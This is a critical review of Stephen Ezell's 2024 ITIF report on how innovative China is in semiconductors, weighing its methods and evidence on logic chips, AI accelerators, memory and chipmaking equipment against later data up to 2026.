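# Stephen Ezell's "How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?": findings, evidence and policy advice

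## What the report asked and how it measured innovation

*How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* is an August 2024 policy report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Semiconductors, or chips, compute and store data in everything from cars to data centres, and China's government has spent heavily since 2014 to build an industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Stephen Ezell, ITIF's vice president for global innovation policy, asked whether Chinese chip firms had become innovators or were still copying, and how far they trailed the world's leaders. He found that the answer differs across parts of the industry.

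| Part of the industry | Verdict in August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Making the most advanced logic chips (chips that compute) in volume | About five years behind |
| Designing logic chips for phones and AI | Perhaps two years behind |
| Memory chips | Several years further behind than in design |
| Chipmaking equipment | Further behind still, by one estimate as many as five generations |
| Packaging and testing | A large market share, but well behind at the leading edge |
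| Software for designing chips | Some early successes, a long way to go |
| Older kinds of chip | Competitive, on price more than on innovation |

A lag here is the time between a leading firm reaching a capability and a Chinese firm reaching it. ITIF's press release, *China's Semiconductor Strategy Produces Uneven Results*, summarized the lags as "two to five years" in most of design and fabrication. That range excludes equipment, where Ezell thought China was weakest.

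Ezell already had a position on the subject when he wrote the 2024 report. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, he had described the damage that Chinese "innovation mercantilism" was doing to American industries (Ezell, 2022). In the report, he disputes the complacent American belief that China copies while the United States invents. He argues that copiers with lower costs have driven out innovators before, for instance in solar panels and telecom equipment, and that nobody has shown China must remain a copier.

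The report belongs to a series on ten Chinese industries, "Can China Innovate?", which the Smith Richardson Foundation funded. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, summarized the results a month later in *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries*. He put China ahead or level in two industries, near the lead in four and lagging in four. Semiconductors were among the four lagging industries, and the only one of them where he called China's pace of progress "modest" rather than "rapid". He attributed this partly to export controls on equipment. His rating is hard to reconcile with Ezell's own description of China as "rapidly closing the gap" across much of chip production.

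### How a chip is made

Engineers first design the circuit, using electronic design automation software to lay out and check billions of tiny switches called transistors. A factory, or fab, then builds the circuit layer by layer on a silicon disc, the wafer. For each layer, machines deposit a film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive resist, and print a pattern on the resist by shining light through a mask, a step known as lithography. The fab then washes away part of the resist and etches the uncovered film, leaving the pattern. In the last stage, packaging and testing, a plant cuts the wafer into chips, tests them, and encloses and wires each one for use in a device.

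Few companies do all of this. Intel and Samsung design and make their own chips. Nvidia and Apple design chips but leave the manufacturing to foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and the largest in mainland China is SMIC in Shanghai. Besides logic chips, the industry makes memory chips, which store data. These include high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack and place beside an AI chip to supply it with data quickly.

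Manufacturing processes come in generations, or nodes, which the industry names in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A 5 nm process is newer than a 7 nm one and fits more transistors into the same area, but these names no longer match any dimension of the chip. Ezell quotes an analyst who mistakenly describes chips as "28 nanometers wide", and does not correct the error. He counts processes below 14 nm as advanced. Chips made at 28 nm or larger are mature-node chips, or "legacy" chips in much of his text, and are used in cars, household appliances and medical devices.

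How fine a pattern a fab can print depends mostly on its lithography machines. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), while newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which prints finer patterns. The Dutch firm ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing EUV. A fab without EUV can still make features too small for a single DUV exposure by building one layer in several rounds of patterning, but this technique, called multiple patterning, is slow and expensive.

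### Export controls up to August 2024

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. According to Ezell's summary, in October 2022 the United States restricted the sale to China of powerful AI chips and of equipment that could make chips below 20 nm, which covered both DUV and EUV machines. That December the Commerce Department added YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, to its Entity List of foreign organisations to which American firms may sell controlled goods only under licence. It added Biren, which designs AI chips, in October 2023. That month the United States also extended its rules to some mid-range DUV machines, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). By the time of that statement, the Dutch government had also partly withdrawn a licence for two newer DUV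 models, which affected a few Chinese customers.

Ezell's account of the Dutch export controls is incomplete. He describes the agreement that Washington reached with the Dutch government in June 2023 as a limit on sales of "leading-edge EUV equipment" to China. But the Netherlands had restricted EUV sales since 2019, according to ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls*. The June 2023 rules changed the treatment of DUV by requiring ASML to get a licence for every shipment of its most advanced immersion DUV machines, the NXT:2000i and later models, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement*. The rules took effect on 1 September and do not mention China by name, as Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* points out. EUV exports moved under the new law at the same time, according to a news report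 that Fred Chen reposted on an industry forum. Ezell's omission of DUV matters because SMIC uses DUV machines to make its most advanced chips.

### What counts as innovation, and the three methods

Throughout the series, ITIF defines innovation as bringing new products or services to market at scale, so an invention or a scientific result does not qualify by itself. As a rough rule, it considers a firm to be at the leading edge if it is no more than a year behind the first in the world to do something. Even a two-year lag in chip design therefore makes China a follower. ITIF also looks mainly at new products rather than new ways of making them, because firms keep their processes secret. That choice suits cars better than chips, where firms compete mainly on the manufacturing process. Ezell ignores it in practice, since some of his best evidence of Chinese ingenuity concerns multiple patterning,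 a manufacturing technique.

Rankings can depend on how innovation is measured. *What can Europe learn from China's critical-tech innovation push?* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, looked at frontier breakthroughs and the companies behind them. It found that the United States leads in semiconductors overall but that China excels in fabrication, where Ezell saw a five-year lag. Both findings can be true, because a country may produce new ideas about fabrication without yet making the best chips in volume.

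Ezell lists three methods: company case studies, expert interviews with a roundtable, and data on papers and patents.

For the case studies, Ezell says he drew Chinese chip companies at random from the 2023 EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard, the European Commission's list of the 2,500 companies that spend the most on research. This is a sensible population to draw from, since a list of that length covered 90 percent of the world's private research spending in 2014, according to ITIF's *Tracking R&D Leadership* (2026). But according to the September synthesis, ITIF chose 44 firms "mostly at random" from the 679 Chinese ones on the list, first selecting at least two to fit each industry study and then drawing the rest by chance. Biren and SMIC, the only two firms in Ezell's case studies, may therefore not have been chosen at random. ITIF's staff scored each of the 44 firms from 1 (a pure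 copier) to 10 (ahead of the world), with an average of 6, but Ezell doesn't give the score for either chip firm.

Two case studies are few for an industry with this many parts. Neither firm makes memory or equipment, and there is no case study of Huawei, whose phone chip is central to the two-year figure. The Biren study is also weak evidence. Its claims that the company's BR100 chip set a world record for computing power and ran three times faster than rivals' flagship products trace back to Biren's own news releases. Ezell dates both Biren's Entity List entry and an American request that TSMC stop making its chips to October 2023, but the article he cites is from October 2022. He also converts the 4.7 billion yuan that Biren raised into $6.6 million, when it is about $650 million at the exchange rate he uses elsewhere. The error changes none of the verdicts, but it makes what he calls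 a record fundraising for a Chinese chip firm look trivial.

The SMIC study is better because it relies on physical evidence from TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and examines them. TechInsights found that SMIC's 7 nm process was comparable to other companies' 7 nm processes.

The second method is less well documented. ITIF held its roundtable on 25 October 2023 and promised participants anonymity so that they would speak freely. It mostly avoided interviewing experts in China, partly because of official limits on what they may tell foreigners and partly because it doubted they would be objective. Ezell names only one roundtable speaker, Jimmy Goodrich of the research organisation RAND. He reports that "industry observers" at the event thought China lacked leading-edge packaging, but the endnote credits only Goodrich.

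Some of this was unavoidable, because China publishes far less about its technology than it once did. Ezell cites *The Economist* as reporting that officials treat chip breakthroughs and setbacks as state secrets, and that people who disclose them risk arrest. An outsider in 2024 had to work from teardowns, trade journalism and informed opinion. Still, much of the report's judgement comes from newspaper quotations and a handful of commentators, above all Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis and the China analyst Paul Triolo. The report has more than 200 endnotes, but its conclusions rest on fewer independent sources than that number suggests.

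### The indicators

Readers can check the arithmetic behind data on research spending, papers and patents, but the synthesis calls such indicators the "least useful" of the three methods. The chip figures support that judgment because they conflict with one another.

China looks weakest on research intensity, which is spending on research and development as a share of sales. In 2022 its chip industry spent 7.6 percent of sales on research, against 18.8 percent in the United States, 15 percent in the EU, 11 percent in Taiwan, 9.1 percent in South Korea and 8.3 percent in Japan. China's share was down from 8.4 percent in 2018. The ratio shows roughly how much of its income an industry puts into future products, but it is a poor guide to who leads. Taiwan has the world's foremost foundry, TSMC, and South Korea is a power in memory, yet both have ratios closer to China's than to that of the United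 States. Design firms, which spend on engineers and own no fabs, probably raise the American average a good deal. Engineers also cost less in China, so the same spending buys more research. Using figures adjusted for wages and economic size, ITIF's *China Is Rapidly Catching Up in Advanced Industry R&D* (2026) finds the American lead narrowing across nine industries.

In 2021–2022 Chinese applicants filed 37,865 semiconductor patent applications, 55 percent of the world's total and about twice the 18,223 filed by American applicants. Ezell concedes that China has paid people to file regardless of the idea's merit, so the count reflects incentives as well as invention. His chart presents the applications "by country of origin," but its endnote describes a count by filing office, under which a Samsung application filed in Beijing would count as Chinese.

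To test patent quality, Ezell compares grant rates in 2020, which he gives as 11 percent for China and 27 percent for Japan. These are probably not grant rates in the ordinary sense. Japan's is 2,679 grants divided by 9,963 applications, and the 2,679 appears to include only patents that came through the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an inventor use one international application to seek patents in many countries. China had 3,474 grants by that route. For that to be 11 percent, there must have been about 32,000 applications, which looks like all Chinese semiconductor applications and not just the international ones. If so, the 11 percent mainly reflects how few Chinese applicants sought protection abroad, not how many applications examiners rejected. That is still useful to know, because foreign patents are expensive and firms tend to seek them for inventions they expect to sell.

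Counts of patents obtained outside China are more informative. In 2020 Chinese filers obtained 2,335 semiconductor patent families across the five largest patent offices, up from 420 in 2010 but behind South Korea's 3,645 and Japan's 2,990. The endnote for these figures lists classification codes for nuclear engineering, probably left over from ITIF's study of nuclear power, so readers cannot use it to verify them. At the US patent office, Chinese grants grew twelvefold between 2010 and 2022 but still trailed those of the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The report lists as a key takeaway that Chinese entities passed American and Japanese ones in patents granted in 2022, but no 2022 count in the text supports this. The pattern is similar across the whole economy. The Federal Reserve's *An Assessment of China's Innovative Capacity* (2025) reports that Chinese patents per person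 reached the American level by 2016, while patents filed across the five offices stayed low.

China does well on research papers. Ezell takes his figures from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which ranked institutions in advanced chip design and fabrication by h-index, the largest number *h* such that an institution has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Seven of the top 20 were Chinese, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences in sixth place. Five Chinese institutions made the top 20 in a separate ranking based on papers among the most-cited tenth. The institute judged that the United States still led research in the field. These rankings are good evidence of scientific talent and a supply of trained engineers, but they give little indication of whether a fab can turn a result into millions of working chips, and much of what TSMC or ASML knows never appears in a journal.

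The figure closest to ITIF's own definition of innovation is each country's share of world chip sales, which Ezell gives only as background. Chinese companies had 7.2 percent in 2023 and American companies 50.2 percent. Even this figure needs careful reading, because Taiwan has only 7 percent of sales although Ezell says it produces 60 percent of the world's chips. The sale of an Nvidia chip apparently counts as American, whoever manufactured it.

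## Advanced logic chips: the five-year and two-year gaps

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor that few Western analysts had thought China could make. Huawei's HiSilicon unit designed the processor, the Kirin 9000S, and SMIC manufactured it on its N+2 process without EUV machines. The chip is central to Ezell's two best-known figures, China's five-year lag in manufacturing and two-year lag in design.

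### How SMIC made a 7 nm chip without EUV

The difficulty lies in the pitch, which is the distance from one line of a pattern to the next. A DUV machine can print lines roughly 80 nm apart in one exposure. A 7 nm process needs wires about 40 nm apart, and it needs even closer spacing for the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current through each transistor. In self-aligned double patterning, a common form of multiple patterning, a fab halves the pitch like this:

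1. It prints a row of temporary lines, or mandrels, 80 nm apart.
2. It coats them with a thin film that covers their tops and sides.
3. It etches the film off the flat surfaces, leaving a narrow wall on each side of every mandrel.
4. It removes the mandrels. Two walls remain for each one, so the lines are now 40 nm apart.
5. It etches this pattern into the layer below, using further masks to cut the lines to length.

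Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats steps 2 to 4, using the first walls as mandrels for a second set, which divides the original pitch by four. The method is called "self-aligned" because the mandrels determine where the final lines go, so the fab does not have to fit a second set of printed lines between the first. The cuts still need their own masks, which must line up almost perfectly.

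Each extra patterning round takes up machine time, so a fab with the same equipment finishes fewer wafers. It also adds more chances of a defect or a misplaced edge, and one bad layer can ruin a chip. Edge placement errors get worse as a fab adds rounds, according to Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*.

Ezell writes that SMIC made the Kirin 9000S with double patterning. He treats self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) as a later development, citing a Huawei patent filing reported in March 2024 and an earlier patent held by SiCarrier, a state-backed Chinese firm. In his conclusion, he confuses the two techniques, describing Huawei's "effort to apply double patterning (the SASQ example)".

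Even the account in the body of the report is probably too simple. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, gives measurements of SMIC's next process, N+3. Its figures imply that the finest wires in N+2 were about 40 nm apart, which double patterning can produce. But the fins in N+3 are about 32 nm apart, which requires quadruple patterning, and TechInsights saw little change in fin spacing between the two processes. SMIC was therefore probably already using quadruple patterning for N+2's fins in 2023.

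Ezell is also unclear about how many such chips SMIC could make. He says the technique is hard to use at volume, and that analysts expected Huawei to ship only 7 million of the phones in 2023 and perhaps 40 million in 2024. He also quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who called N+2 a real high-volume process with strong yields (the share of chips that work). Forty million phones a year would count as high volume by most standards. Ezell never says what volume he means, so readers cannot tell when SMIC would have met his test.

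### Where the two figures come from

Ezell cites support for the five-year figure but gives no calculation. His endnote cites a *Foreign Affairs* op-ed by Hanna Dohmen, Jacob Feldgoise and Charles Kupchan about the 2022 export controls, according to *The Limits of the China Chip Ban* (2024), a notice from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. He also quotes G. Dan Hutcheson, vice chair of TechInsights, who said that Chinese firms were two generations behind in 2024, as they had been five and ten years earlier. Leading foundries have brought out a new generation every two to three years, so two generations equal four to six years.

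The third support for the five-year estimate is weaker. In January 2024, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, estimated the gap at ten years. Ezell replies that it "is probably half that now" but doesn't explain why he halves it. He later adds that "most analysts" would say closer to five years than two, but cites none of them. The five-year figure is reasonable, given the dates below, but it is a consensus estimate.

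The two-year figure has less evidence behind it than the five-year one, because it depends on two commentators' opinion of one phone chip. ITIF's press release states it without qualification for the design of logic chips in general. The report itself says that analysts put the design and features of the Mate 60 Pro within 18 to 24 months of its competitors. The 18 months comes from a single podcast in December 2023, on which Patel and Doug O'Loughlin, who writes the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, compared the phone's Kirin chip with a Qualcomm chip that Samsung had manufactured. Ezell gives no source for the 24 months, though Patel had also written that the Kirin would have been among the leading chips in 2021, two years before its release.

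### Calculating the lag

The release dates of phones with 7 nm chips offer a simple check on the five-year gap. In late 2018 Apple and Huawei were the only companies selling such phones, and TSMC made both processors, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). SMIC's first 7 nm phone chip went on sale in August 2023, a little under five years later. The comparison is fair because SemiAnalysis judged in 2023 that SMIC's N+2 process was similar to TSMC's 7 nm process of 2018.

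Ezell's claim concerns volume production, so 2023 is a better date than 2021 for SMIC's start at 7 nm. TechInsights found that SMIC had been able to make 7 nm chips since 2021, and identified one in a Bitcoin-mining machine. Counting from that chip reduces the lag to three years, but a mining chip is a relatively easy first product.

The same calculation also gives a lag of about five years for N+3, the process SMIC used for the Kirin 9030 chip in Huawei's Mate 80 phones of late 2025. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre in N+3 and 107.7 million in N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7 nm process. TSMC began volume production on N6 around the end of 2020.

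Other yardsticks give other answers:

| What is compared | Chinese chip | Leader's equivalent | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 7 nm chip of any kind | SMIC mining chip, 2021 | TSMC, 2018 | About 3 years |
| 7 nm phone chips in volume | Kirin 9000S, August 2023 | TSMC, late 2018 | About 5 years |
| Transistor density | Kirin 9030, late 2025 | TSMC N6, late 2020 | About 5 years |
| Generation in production, late 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm class | TSMC, 2 nm | Three generations |
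| Graphics speed in phones | Kirin 9030, late 2025 | Flagship phones of 2022 | About 3 years |
| Processor speed for the same power | Kirin 9030, late 2025 | Apple's M1, 2020 | More than 5 years |

The last two rows describe the same chip. Huawei can make a chip faster by adding circuits, as it did when it went from four graphics units to six, but an older process still uses more energy per operation. Ahmad and Wagner found that one of Apple's small, low-power cores was 20 percent faster on integer work than the Kirin 9030's best core, while drawing 1 watt to the Kirin core's 4.5. American Affairs' *The Evolution of China’s Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* warned in 2024 that the three-year figure some analysts drew from teardowns can mislead.

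These dates do not fit Ezell's statement that China is "rapidly closing the gap" across many parts of chip production. He three times quotes Hutcheson's remark about a constant gap, and Hutcheson was right about advanced logic manufacturing. SMIC was about five years behind with both N+2 and N+3. It has fallen further behind when measured in generations, because the leaders were making 3 nm chips in 2023, two generations ahead of SMIC, and TSMC had moved on to 2 nm by the end of 2025.

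Finished phone chips show no sign of catching up either. In 2023, SemiAnalysis staff put the Kirin 9000S about 18 months behind, and in 2026 the firm compared the Kirin 9030 to three-year-old Android flagships. The first figure was a remark on a podcast and the second came from benchmarks, so the gap may seem to have widened partly because the methods differed. Ezell's evidence shows that SMIC did better than outsiders expected, which is an achievement, but it does not show that SMIC was catching up with the leaders.

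### The 5 nm forecast

Ezell quotes Patel's September 2023 forecast that, if restrictions did not change, Huawei and SMIC would have "a true 5nm-based chip in 2025 or 2026". Ezell adds that N+3, the process meant to produce it, should fit 130 million transistors into a square millimetre.

N+3 arrived on time, but its measured density is 13 percent below the expected figure, and Ahmad and Wagner class it as SMIC's third 7 nm process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* likewise found it "significantly less scaled" than commercial 5 nm processes. Patel's forecast was conditional, and the United States did tighten its rules a month after he made it, so the lower density may partly reflect the controls.

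SMIC's achievement is still impressive. The finest wires in N+3 are 32.5 nm apart, closer than the 36 nm in the first processors made on Intel's newest process, 18A. SMIC reached that spacing with quadruple patterning, which left the wires alternating between about 21.5 and 24 nm wide. But tighter spacing in one layer does not make N+3 a better process overall. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* answers "Not really" to the question of whether N+3 can compete with Intel's and TSMC's best.

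The next step looks harder. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 process could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's 5 nm process, but only by using quadruple patterning on more layers, which would raise costs. The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to move to N+4 in late 2028. TSMC was making 5 nm chips for Apple and Huawei in 2020, so the lag at this density would be about eight years unless a phone chip uses N+4 sooner.

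Huawei plans to get round the limit by stacking two layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports a 54 percent gain in density for its 2026 phone chip, but it calculates density by dividing the number of transistors in both layers by the area of one. The transistors are no smaller, so a folded chip would not fulfil the forecast of a true 5 nm process.

### AI chips

Ezell was fairly optimistic about China's AI chips. He quoted an anonymous observer who thought Huawei's best Ascend chip was comparable in most respects to Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. He also quoted Patel's prediction that within two years Chinese firms would use SMIC's 7 nm process to make significant volumes of chips equal to Nvidia's older A100.

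Huawei did produce Ascend chips in volume, but SMIC was not the only manufacturer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 of the chips in 2025. A teardown of that year's leading model, the Ascend 910C, found logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made by TSMC. Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through an intermediary, despite the export controls.

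In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's output for the year with Nvidia's:

- Huawei would make about 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia about 5.9 million, or roughly four times as many.
- Huawei's Ascend 950 has a peak speed of 2 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) in a 4-bit number format, against 13.5 for Nvidia's B300. That is a ratio of nearly seven.
- Multiplying the two ratios gives a difference of 26 or 27 times in total computing power, which Epoch AI rounds to 25.

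Converting each company's output into the equivalent number of H100s gives a similar result, with 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output is under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range. The estimate for Huawei is less certain than the one for Nvidia because it depends on guesses about stockpiled and smuggled memory. The speeds are theoretical peaks, and Epoch AI thinks they overstate Huawei's performance because its software is less mature. On memory bandwidth, which matters more than raw speed for some AI work, the gap per chip is only about two to one.

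Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, summarize Epoch AI's findings as a lag of around four years, likely to last until 2030. The full report gives a range of three to four years. One reason for the estimate is that the Ascend 950 has about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Because Huawei has not yet matched the H100, this comparison puts it more than four years behind on speed. A comparison with Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024, shows a four-year gap more clearly, since the first Ascend likely to come close to it is the 970, due in late 2028.

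The difference in computing power can grow even if the lag in years stays the same. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next chips to improve faster than Huawei's, widening the gap in speed per chip from about 7 times to about 17.5 times by 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) similarly projected a gap of 17 times in 2027. Huawei wires thousands of chips into one system to compensate, but that has not made up for the smaller supply of chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated from satellite images that Huawei's flagship AI data centre has about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

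Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that Huawei had since brought its next chips forward by several quarters and doubled the expected 4-bit speed of one of them. The Ascend 960DT should now arrive in early 2027, according to Thompson (2026) in *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'*. Somala and Bye knew of the new schedule and still put the lag at around four years. They attribute part of the planned gain to circuits better suited to low-precision arithmetic, a design improvement that requires nothing new from SMIC.

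Supply remains short whatever the schedule. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand in China. One limit is SMIC's 7 nm capacity. SMIC is now licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry group, at the government's direction. But Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the tighter limit for now, as did Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

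### Can a design lag be separated from a manufacturing lag?

Ezell discusses design and manufacturing together because, he says, China's progress in one is so closely linked to its progress in the other. He nevertheless gives a separate figure for each. His conclusion puts China about half a decade behind in its ability "to design and manufacture" the most advanced logic chips at volume, which is inconsistent with a two-year lag in design.

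Huawei's history suggests that much of its apparent lag in chip design is due to manufacturing. When TSMC made its chips, Huawei shared the lead with Apple at 7 nm in 2018 and was among TSMC's first 5 nm customers in 2020. Its products fell behind after it lost access to TSMC.

Biren had a similar experience. It designed its BR100 AI chip for TSMC's 7 nm process, but then lost access to TSMC and had to turn to SMIC. The BR100 has 77 billion transistors, close to the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. Ezell treats the BR100 as a rival to the H100, but the article he cites for its specifications compares its speed with that of Nvidia's previous generation, which dates from 2020.

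Manufacturing limits also affect chip design. The Ascend 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield, which falls exponentially as dies get larger. Its example assumes that 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect rate, about 18 percent of the larger Ascend dies and 35 percent of the smaller ones would be free of defects. Designers can often switch off the faulty part of an AI chip and use the rest, so real yields may be higher, but smaller dies would still waste less silicon.

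Measuring how much work a processor does in each clock cycle partly separates design from manufacturing, since a better manufacturing process mostly helps a chip run faster or use less power. Ahmad and Wagner use this measure to place the Kirin 9030's main core level with a 2021 design from Arm, the British firm whose processor designs most phones use, and its middle cores level with a 2023 Arm design. That implies a design lag of two to four years in late 2025. The separation is only partial because a denser process also gives designers more transistors, which they can use to do more work in each cycle.

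Design also affects manufacturing. Part of N+3's density comes from layout choices, such as placing an electrical contact over the working part of a transistor instead of beside it. TSMC's N6 does not do this. SMIC had to make such a layout manufacturable, and Huawei had to design within SMIC's rules. Ezell's two-year figure is therefore best understood as an estimate of how far one Huawei phone trailed its rivals in 2023, a gap that partly reflects SMIC's limitations.

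## Memory, equipment, packaging and mature-node chips

Ezell's 2024 assessment is most out of date on memory. He thought China's two main memory makers had advanced quickly until about 2020 and then fallen behind. By late 2026 both were among the world's largest suppliers, although no Chinese company yet made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume.

### Memory

Computers use two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data a processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off. NAND flash, used in phones and solid-state drives, keeps data without power. China's main NAND maker is YMTC in Wuhan, and its main DRAM maker is CXMT in Hefei. Both began with state money, $24 billion for YMTC's first factory and $8 billion from a Hefei investment fund for CXMT.

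NAND makers add capacity mostly by stacking memory cells in more layers, so they depend less on fine lithography than logic foundries do. YMTC was good at this. Ezell cites a TechInsights finding that it released the first chip with more than 200 layers, ahead of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. That release, in late 2022, doesn't fit his statement that the company had lost ground since about 2020. Its real setback came that December, when the United States put it on the Entity List. YMTC laid off a tenth of its staff and bought less equipment. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce thought it might leave the 3D NAND market, according to I-Connect007's *YMTC Could Abandon Market for 3D NAND Flash by 2024*.

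YMTC stayed in the market and grew. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) ranked it third in the world in the second quarter of 2026, with 14 percent of NAND shipments. Its share was 16 percent in the third quarter, with shipments up about 50 percent in a year, according to Counterpoint figures in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (2026). YMTC ranked only fifth by revenue because it sells fewer of the expensive drives that data centres buy. Even so, it had 14 percent of world NAND revenue by early 2026, Kwon (2026) reported in the Korean article *YMTC speeds up its pursuit of Samsung and SK*. Before the Entity List decision, analysts had expected YMTC to pass 10 percent of the market by 2027.

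Kwon attributes part of this growth to a technique called Xtacking. YMTC makes the memory cells on one wafer and the circuits that control them on another, then bonds the two. It can use a different process for each and add layers with equipment it already has. The company is mass-producing chips with 267 layers and developing ones with more than 300, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026).

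Ezell's other evidence of decline comes from a figure he misread. He writes that TrendForce expected the Chinese industry's share of the NAND market to fall from 31 percent in 2023 to 18 percent by 2024. Ao, Chiao and Wang (2023) made that forecast for TrendForce in *Strict Restrictions Imposed by US CHIPS Act*, and it covered all factories in China, whoever owned them. Samsung's Xi'an plant had about 17 percent of world capacity and SK Hynix's Dalian plant had 9 percent. South Korean companies therefore owned some 26 of the 31 points. Chinese firms had only about 5, so they could not have accounted for a 13-point fall on their own, even if YMTC had closed.

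The analysts expected the fall because the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidizes chip factories, limits what its beneficiaries may build in China. Ezell also dates the forecast fall a year early. The table in Evertiq's *US CHIPS Act will slow down Chinese chip development for years* gives forecasts of 24 percent for 2024 and 18 percent for 2025. Ezell's DRAM forecast, a drop to 12 percent by 2025, is also flawed because it includes SK Hynix's large plant in Wuxi. Despite the expected limits on upgrading, Samsung was converting its Xi'an plant to more than 200 layers in 2026, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Xi'an NAND Output Reportedly Dips 5%–6% Amid 200+ Layer Shift* (2026).

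CXMT has also done better than forecasters expected. In February 2025, TrendForce predicted in *CXMT's Fast-Paced Capacity Build-Up Faces Potential Impact from US Trade Restrictions* (2025) that export controls would cut CXMT's output, because American suppliers were withdrawing staff from its fabs. Instead, Park (2026) reported in the Korean article *CXMT's third-quarter DRAM share reaches 9%* that CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 9 percent a year later, putting it fourth behind Samsung (38 percent), SK Hynix (29 percent) and Micron (21 percent).

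CXMT's revenue for the quarter was 118.7 billion yuan, or about $17.6 billion, seven times as much as a year earlier. Most of the increase came from a worldwide shortage. The DRAM market grew 4.7-fold by value, while shipments measured in bits rose only about 4 percent. CXMT therefore outgrew the market by a factor of about 1.5, a real gain but much smaller than the sevenfold rise in its revenue. Two weeks after CXMT's shares began trading in Shanghai, investors valued the company at $545 billion, according to Chen Qingrui (2026), in *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier*.

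High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to make than ordinary DRAM because manufacturers must stack eight or more DRAM dies and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. One bad die or connection can ruin the stack. If each of eight layers had an 85 percent chance of coming out right, only 27 percent of the stacks would work. In 2024 Ezell quoted an investment director, Nori Chiou, who thought Chinese firms were a decade behind their rivals in HBM.

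That now looks too pessimistic. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, reported in October that CXMT planned to start making HBM3E, the generation in many current AI chips. Mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in March 2024, so CXMT would be about three years behind. But Hess also reported that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's output worked. Samsung and SK Hynix are already expanding supply of the next generation, HBM4. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, noted in November that Huawei ships HBM without naming its maker.

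### Chipmaking equipment

Lithography was China's weakest point in 2024. Its leading developer, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), was selling machines for 90 nm and older chips. Reports emerged in December 2023 that SMEE had developed a machine for 28 nm chips. The evidence was thin because the original source soon deleted its report, according to the headline of the article Ezell cites. He still quotes an observer who called the machine "a major leap", but adds that analysts doubted SMEE could soon mass-produce it.

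Ezell points out that TSMC was making 28 nm chips by 2011, which suggests a lag of at least 12 years. But the 28 nm label is misleading, because SMIC makes its 7 nm chips with DUV machines and multiple patterning, and a Chinese DUV machine as good as ASML's could do the same. SMEE's claim doesn't establish the two things that matter, which are how precisely the machine lines up one pattern with the next and how many wafers it can process in an hour.

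Work on both kinds of lithography has continued. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing a DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. In December, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip, and it was still far from a machine that could run continuously in a factory.

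Chinese firms do better in other equipment. The largest is Naura, followed by AMEC. Ezell describes AMEC as a maker of deposition equipment, but its main business is etching. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 4 percent in 2019 to an estimated 14 percent in 2023, according to Bernstein Research figures that Ezell reproduces.

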